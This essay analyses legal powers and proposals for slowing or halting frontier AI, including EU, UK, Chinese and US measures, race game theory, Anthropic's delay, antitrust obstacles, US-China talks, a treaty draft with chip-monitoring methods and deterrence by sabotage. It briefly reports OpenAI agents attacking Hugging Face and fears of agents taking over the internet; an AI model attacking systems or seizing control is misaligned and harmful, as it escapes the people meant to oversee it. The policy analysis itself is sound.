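The European Union has the clearest legal power now in force to remove a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model where it considers this necessary and appropriate. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

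This power applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but only to what they offer there. A developer could withdraw its model from the European market and keep running it everywhere else. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so it gives the Commission little power over training, especially training done in another country.

The Commission also has to learn about a problem before it can act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it is unclear what counts as an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI has not revealed whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month.

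In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems. The minister would first have to determine that there was a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. Operators would have to rehearse shutdowns and install the equipment to carry them out. They would get notice where possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government had not accepted it, according to TechRound.

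Sobel's amendment is unusual because it covers data centres as well as developers. A minister could have the machines turned off without knowing whose model was running on them, which could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack. However, this power would apply only to data centres in Britain.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI services to the public to follow rules on content and training data, and many need a security assessment first. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Like the European Act, the rules exempt development that doesn't involve offering a service to the public.

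In practice, Chinese officials have more influence than these rules suggest. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its main app. The government could probably stop a Chinese developer's training run by similar means, without a law about AI. A Chinese company would also have less chance than Anthropic of resisting in court. But the Chinese government couldn't recall the open-weight models that Chinese developers have already published.

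The American government would gain the most from a clear power to halt AI, because so much of the industry is in the United States. Its powers are also the least settled of any government's. The table compares the main powers and proposals as of late 2026.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Territorial reach | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | National security or foreign policy concern about an export | Commerce Department | Exports from the US, and foreign nationals' access inside it | Yes; used against two models in June 2026 |
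| US emergency economic powers | Declared emergency with a largely foreign source | President | Transactions under US jurisdiction with a foreign party | Yes; doubtful for domestic AI |
| US Defense Production Act | Need of national defence | President, through agencies | US companies | Temporary law that Congress must renew; doubtful for a halt |
| US Communications Act, section 606(c) | War or national emergency | President | Devices in the US | Yes; untested on AI |
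| US Federal Power Act | Electricity shortage or threat to the grid | Secretary of energy; the president must first declare a grid security emergency for some orders | US electricity system | Yes; not designed for AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident, outside testing | Secretary of homeland security | Large companies under US jurisdiction | No; in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce, with court review afterwards | Frontier developers in US commerce | No; in committee |
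| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk, shown in court | Federal judge | Models under US jurisdiction | No; a draft |
| Amodei's principles | Risky training | US government | Developers under US jurisdiction | No; an outline |
| White House Accord | None for a halt | Each company | Six signatories | Signed, but voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Commission considers action necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Models on the EU market | Yes; fines since August 2026 |
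| British amendment | Catastrophic risk to services, security or life | Government minister | Data centres and AI systems in Britain | No; lacked government support when proposed |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Serious or uncorrected violation | Chinese regulators | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Yes, since August 2023 |

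## What happens when one AI company slows down alone?

A frontier developer may decline to stop its own training runs because it would take the losses alone, while most of the benefit depends on whether its competitors also stop. Its customers and researchers can move to a rival, and its investors expect growth. If the main danger comes from whichever company first builds very powerful AI, the danger remains when one company slows down, because a competitor can build it instead.

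Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities in its models, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Some of its investors also wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, although another investor told Axios that the company's warnings were credible.

### A model of the race

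*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

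Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If all n teams choose the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

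s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. Safety increases when skill matters more (a higher μ), because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions.

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2, which means the range of capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

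| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When every team knows everyone's capability, the danger depends on the gap between the best team and the runner-up. Say the gap is 0.3 and e = 1, so losing is worth nothing to a team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2. The runner-up would take that risk, because it would then have almost a 20% chance of success. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up can't get ahead even with no precautions, and wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

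A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win, so the middle column is usually a little safer than the right-hand one. The right-hand column can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. When skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the middle column slightly safer, because a weak team is then even less likely to win.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner and each team chooses its precautions once, whereas AI companies release AI models every few months and can change course. But in 2026, as in the model, a developer that learns a rival is just behind it has a reason to cut corners that it wouldn't have with a long lead.

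### Two companies and an auditor

A smaller example shows how slowing down alone can leave a company worse off without making a disaster less likely. Companies A and B each choose to pace (slow down) or to race. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it finishes first. If the winner's AI works, the outcome is worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the other company. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to both. The winner's AI has a 90% chance of working if the winner paced and a 60% chance if it raced.

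If both pace, each expects 0.9 × (100 + 20)/2 = 54. The same calculation gives the other payoffs, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 54, 54 | 12, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 12 | 36, 36 |

If B paces, A gets 60 by racing and 54 by pacing. If B races, A gets 36 by racing and 12 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both race and get 36 each, though both would prefer the 54 they would get if they both paced. If A paces while B races, A gets 24 points less than it would by racing, and the chance of disaster stays at 40%.

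Suppose A promises to pace as long as an auditor confirms that B is pacing, and to race otherwise. If B believes this and the auditor is reliable, B can no longer get 60 by racing while A paces. B now gets 54 if it paces and 36 if it races, so it paces. If B makes the same promise, A faces the same choice.

An imperfect auditor can be enough. Let p be the chance that it catches cheating early enough for the other company to start racing too. The cheating company then expects 36p + 60(1 − p), which is less than 54 once p is above 25%. But the required p depends heavily on how dangerous the companies think racing is. If they believe that AI built in a race would work 80% of the time, p has to be above 81%. Companies that are less worried about AI therefore need much stricter checks before they can trust each other.

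A company could also pause first and see who follows. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one frontier developer stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if others don't pause. If they don't, the company loses only the time it spent paused. But Irving warns that a conditional promise isn't necessarily easier to get from a company than an unconditional one, because the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, which companies tend not to do.

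Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how an auditor might produce better evidence. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort them by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In their example, a company that starts pacing cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. The company gives up less than it would by leaving chips idle, because it keeps using them and may earn more from customers.

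A company could cheat by hiding some chips or mislabelling jobs. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline and that they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

Audits of this sort could avoid the race model's problem with information. In that model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, whereas an audit could reveal only whether a rival is keeping its promise. Auditors would do best to publish whether each company is keeping its promise and disclose as little as possible about its capabilities.

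### The employees' statement and Amodei's call

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but it doesn't ask the signers' employers to slow down.

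Many of the signatories were senior enough to influence what their companies did. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and OpenAI's chief research officer. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

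On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI was helping to build its own successors, which had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought that if companies had an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

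Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly employee-level access so that they could check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was the least demanding because a company can admit evaluators without delaying its next model.

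The call had prominent supporters, but their statements did not commit their companies to anything. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the company was considering slowing down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

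### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

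*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that the delay will slow dangerous AI much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days. The reasoning behind it goes as follows:

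1. Start with the group's model of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Without any delay, this gives a date for the arrival of dangerous capabilities.
2. Move one pretraining run back by six weeks, but let other research continue. Researchers can still test new algorithms and prepare data, with help from the models they already have.
3. Compare the new date with the old one. The inputs are uncertain, so there is a range of possible delays, and the middle of that range is two to three days.

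About 94% of the six-week delay therefore disappears. The most important assumption is that research continues during the delay. A late start would set Anthropic back the full six weeks only if all other work stopped until the run began. When the run begins in January, the company can presumably use what its researchers learned in the meantime to make up part of the lost time.

A second assumption is that existing models are nearly as useful for research as the next one would be. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give this as the reason waiting periods have modest effects in the same forecasting model. Researchers keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly worse. If the delayed model were much better at research, going without it for six weeks would matter more.

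Anthropic also delayed only one run. A 14-day wait is shorter, but the lost time would add up if the company applied the wait to every new model. The table compares the estimates, but only roughly, because the milestones differ.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
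| The same 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones as in Lifland's 14-day estimate | Lifland |
| Waiting 60 days | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

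These estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, and Larsen and Dean published theirs through the same group. Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low. It might be too low because Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, as RogerDearnaley pointed out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. That would slow the research that the estimate assumes will continue.

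Still, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than a hundred for the delay to provide even one year of Amodei's "year or two". The delay may be worthwhile for other reasons. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two days or less.

Amodei is right that six weeks is a lot for Anthropic. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over a rival, it would have given up half of that lead. A company can give up much of its lead and barely delay the arrival of dangerous AI. In the payoff table, this is the position of the company that paces while the other one races.

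### Why the companies can't simply agree

The obvious solution is for the companies to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. The government can prosecute the worst cases as crimes, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

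Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

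*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme that could conflict with this law. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its research, and other developers would be notified and pause related work. They would all resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. A developer can publish its own test results and pause its own work without much legal risk. The legal risk is greater when competitors stop because they have agreed to. A court might accept a narrow safety standard more readily than a limit on how fast everyone may improve, but a company would have to risk breaking the law to find out.

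Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act is one way to provide it. Without something like that, companies have the most legal freedom to slow down separately and hope that others follow, which is the approach least likely to work.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something close to this in November. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would individually adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each would promise not to cross a limit until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. The plan would be easier to defend against an antitrust suit than a contract if each company decided for itself, but companies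 that settled the limits in private talks could still be sued.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within a limit on pretraining loss and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the limit. For example, a model trained never to use the letter Z could be extremely capable and still score badly. They think the proposal would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing.

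### Does restraint spread?

Amodei answers the race model's pessimism with what he calls the "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers then pushes others to copy it. In his November essay, he says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

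In the payoff table, restraint earns a company nothing unless its rival also holds back. But if restraint attracts better researchers, the company gives up less by slowing down, and its rival has a reason of its own to follow. Restraint might also spread for a technical reason. Companies that are behind often *distil* a leader's models, which means training their own models on those models' answers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil or steal. The same should apply to any company that relies on copying, but not to a rival that is nearly level with the leader and does its own research.

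Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is not worth it if those practices are still inadequate. Mowshowitz also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

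The events of late 2026 give Amodei some support on outside evaluators. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and 17 days later six companies signed the White House Accord, which includes an independent auditor or evaluator. Amodei cites the Accord as a similar industry-wide step. But the president had sponsored it, so Anthropic's example was at most one cause. The Accord's promise is also weaker, since an outside auditor may get much less access than an employee.

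There is much less evidence that slowing down spreads. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks in August and was delaying the launch of its coming model, Astra, but both happened before Amodei's call. SmarterX reports that OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that Astra might cross the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. So OpenAI slowed down alone because of problems with its own models, which a race model with only one choice of safety level can't capture. A company that has just had an embarrassing accident may have more to lose than usual by racing.

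Openness has spread more easily. Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return. Companies rarely share such data, and they would need a common measure before they could adopt common limits. But each company can also learn more from the curves about how close its rival is, and in the race model that kind of knowledge increases the danger. Publishing the curves doesn't oblige either company to delay training its next model.

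Practices that require little sacrifice have therefore spread faster than practices that mean giving up a lead, as we would expect from the payoff table. It is too early to tell whether rivals will match Anthropic's delay, because by 4 December they had known about it for only four days. They still have time, since the new run isn't due to start until January.

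## Can rival states decide together to restrict AI?

The United States and China could together stop almost all frontier AI development, because the ten leading developers and most of the world's AI chips are in one country or the other. So far the two governments have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about accidents, but neither has promised to stop any AI development.

Unlike companies, governments can agree to slow AI development without violating antitrust law. But no court can force a great power to keep such an agreement, and rival governments have more to fear from each other than lost sales.

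### Why one country's halt might fail

If Washington halted frontier training at every American company, Chinese developers could carry on. They might progress more slowly for a while, because they have far fewer chips and some of them train on the answers of American models. Given enough time, they could still build the kind of AI that had worried Washington. A halt by China alone would probably delay that AI even less, because most of the chips would still be running in America.

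Each government also has to worry that its rival's AI will work as intended, which could give the rival better weapons, faster research and a stronger economy. A company that loses a race can sell something else, but a government that falls far behind may fear for its country's independence.

A joint halt would ease that fear only if each side could see that the other was complying. Suppose a treaty banned large training runs, and one of 1,000 Chinese data centres was breaking it. If American intelligence had a 90% chance of detecting the violation and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, it would flag about ten innocent sites, and each alarm would have only about an 8% chance of being real (0.9 out of 10.9). No government would want to risk a war on those odds, so it would need someone to inspect the sites from inside.

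Detection also has to come early enough for other states to respond. If a secret project needed twelve months to gain a decisive lead, inspectors could take four months to notice it, governments could take three to agree on a response, and the response could need two more to take effect, leaving three months to spare. But if AI did most of the research and the project needed only six months, the same response would take effect three months too late.

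### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments were both publicly hostile to restrictions on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that President Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. Early on 24 September, before talks with President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said that both countries wanted to leave AI as it was. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", a reference to the Department of Justice.

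Yet China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials from the two countries had already discussed AI at trade talks a few days earlier. By the end of Xi's visit, the governments had agreed on two commitments, and each published them in its own words. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight.

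The table separates these written commitments from what the leaders and their officials said in November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

| Subject | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Written by both governments, September |
| Incident channel | Set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | Written by both governments, September |
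| Military crises | Conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" | In the Chinese text, September; not specific to AI |
| Human control | Ensure that AI always stays under human control | Xi's remark, in the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Guardrails | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remark at the time of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Military AI | Involve humans in major military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's television interview, 20 November |

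The White House and Chinese versions of the September commitments are almost identical. The White House promised another exchange "by" November and China promised one "in" November, and the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote AI. Neither version defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The commitments are statements of intent, not a treaty. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but they were writing a few hours before the White House published its text.

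In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

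The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added very little in writing. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails". The official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails. It attributes the point about human control to Xi alone, and says Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

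Military AI is missing from that account too. The report of an agreement on it comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described the rule more narrowly, as covering "major" military actions. The narrower version is much weaker, because it would let a machine choose a single target without asking anyone. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the rule would work. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had at least put a smaller promise in writing, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

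The governments also disagree about who should make the rules. When asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation altogether on the day of the Shenzhen talks.

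None of this gives either government a right to demand that the other shut down a model. An American official could use the incident channel to ask China to shut one down, but China has not promised to comply, investigate or even reply. If China wanted to help, it would have to act under its own law. The same is true of the United States, whose powers to halt a model are unsettled.

A government also can't warn another about something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took eleven days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had nothing to report for most of that time. The channel could still have been useful afterwards, because China might otherwise have mistaken the attack for a deliberate American operation. Hotlines exist to prevent such mistakes, which is a good reason to have one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again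 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A treaty to halt the most advanced AI

The most detailed plan for a joint halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its members would set up a technical body to track chips and monitor how people use them.

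The draft combines limits on computing with limits on research:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Developers could use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations if they declared the run and accepted monitoring.
- Nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and let inspectors monitor it.
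- Governments would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The main limit is very strict, at 10²⁴ training operations. That is a hundredth of the level at which the FRONTIER Act would start to apply, and about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably took to train. People could keep using existing models.

An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about two years to reach the main limit. The draft can therefore leave smaller clusters alone. Colossus 2 could reach the limit in about eleven minutes, and Huawei's much smaller site at Horinger could reach it in under three and a half hours. Monthly inspections of such sites would reveal almost nothing, so large sites would have to be monitored continuously.

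Inspectors could do some of this without seeing every secret. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method:

1. While a model trains, the chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of its weights.
2. The developer gives inspectors a record of the training, including the data and the weights at various points.
3. Inspectors check that the fingerprints on a random sample of chips match the record.
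4. They rerun a few short stretches of the training to see whether the recorded steps really produce the recorded weights.

The sample can be quite small. If 1% of the chips at a site are secretly being used for a banned run, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

But sampling only works on chips that inspectors know about. New chips would be fairly easy to register because so few factories make them, but old ones would be harder. Chips smuggled into China would leave a gap in the register, and at the top of Epoch AI's range, that gap would be larger than any data centre in the world. The Chinese government may not know where all of those chips are either.

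A member that suspected cheating could ask for an explanation and then demand an inspection. The coalition could impose sanctions on a country that was proven to have violated the agreement, or that refused to join and built dangerous AI anyway. As a last resort, it could disable the AI project by force. Against a great power, that would mean war, a difficulty the Baruch Plan also faced in 1946.

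Even perfect monitoring of chips might not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for past language models by about a factor of three every year. If that rate continues, in three years 10²⁴ operations would train a model as capable as 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations can today, which is slightly more than GPT-4 took. In five years, 10²⁴ operations would match 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, well into the range that the FRONTIER Act covers.

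MIRI proposes a ban on research and limits that the coalition could lower over time. Governments could interview leading researchers, protect whistleblowers and close the large projects where most of the work happens. Researchers also need big experiments to test their ideas, so the limits on chips would slow them down.

This answer is reasonable when people do the research. It is weaker now that AI models do a growing share of it, because the draft would leave existing models in use, and someone could run a capable open-weight model on a cluster too small to register. A halt on these terms might hold for several years, far longer than anything the companies have offered, but it seems unlikely to hold for decades without monitoring ordinary offices.

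Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. Events in late 2026 support this view, though Trump went from rejecting guardrails to talking about joint ones in eight weeks. Still, the treaty would require both countries to close the most valuable part of a huge industry, while a phone line doesn't require them to give up anything.

### Threatening a rival's project

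Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that even without a treaty, states can already stop each other from using AI to seize control of the world, because each can threaten to sabotage the other's project. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

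Suppose one state sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may be able to use the system to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the system and harm everyone. Both outcomes are terrible for the first state, so it has a strong reason to disable the project first. The rival knows this, so it has less reason to try to build superintelligence.

Under MAIM, states threaten to act before a rival's dangerous AI system exists, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack. The damage could also be much smaller, since the target is a project and not a population. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the threats safer by stating which actions would provoke which responses, building large AI data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough to know that nobody is making a bid for dominance. They also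 want states to keep AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive in chips and other technology.

Nobody has to be in charge under this arrangement. Every state that can disable a frontier AI project has a veto over all such projects, and can use it without a vote, inspectors or permission. In that respect, the plan suits today's world, where leverage over AI is spread among holders who don't trust each other.

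Mistaken attacks also become more likely when several states can each decide alone to stop a rival's AI project. Suppose three states can each disable a rival's project, and each has an independent 5% chance every year of wrongly concluding that a rival's project has become intolerable. Over five years, the chance that at least one of them attacks by mistake is about 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The state attacked might treat this as an act of war, and some of these states have nuclear weapons.

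Mistakes are likely because nobody can say exactly when a project becomes intolerable. A missile launch is a single event that radar can detect, but AI improves gradually, and the decisive step might be a new algorithm inside a building that has looked the same for a year. A state could act too early and attack an ordinary business, or act too late, after the developer has copied the model elsewhere.

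Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence has never needed a precise red line. In the Cold War, neither side knew exactly what would make the other fire, and the uncertainty made both more careful. Even a one-in-five chance of losing the whole investment might deter a government from spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a bid for dominance. Large projects are also hard to hide, since they need huge amounts of electricity and thousands of employees, any of whom might talk.

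That reply works better for the construction of huge data centres than for what happens inside them, which outsiders can misjudge as badly as the CIA misjudged the Soviet bomb programme. Truman never attacked that programme, even though only the United States had atomic bombs. A Chinese or American president today would be threatening a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the threat may not be believable until the danger from AI is obvious, and by then it may be too late.

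MAIM also can't settle how fast AI should advance. It might deter a state from a sudden bid for dominance, but both countries could still improve their models month by month, each staying just below what it thinks the other will tolerate. Mutual threats would do little to prevent developers from losing control of an AI system along the way. MIRI's draft would also rely on force in the end, but its members would agree beforehand on what counts as a violation and send inspectors before anyone attacked.

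### Keeping a lead and negotiating from it

Amodei proposes a third approach, in which democracies slow down together but stay ahead, and use their lead to seek an agreement with China. In September he warned that compliance with such an agreement would be hard to verify. In November he welcomed the incident channel and asked the US government to pursue cooperation on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

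The argument is that if American companies are a year ahead, they can spend some of that year on safety without letting China pass them. If they are level, China may pull ahead during any week they spend on it. A country that is behind also has more to gain from a deal that stops the leader from getting further ahead. And if negotiations fail, Amodei would much rather have a democracy in the lead than an authoritarian state.

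The Trump administration acts on a cruder version of this. Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their technological lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent saw no conflict between competing with China and agreeing with it on military AI.

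Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be and how long it would have to last. He argues that a slightly better model wouldn't obviously lead to military domination, because factories, energy, engineers and allies also matter. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he asks why the United States would still be able to control it. Amodei himself warns that the United States might not be able to.

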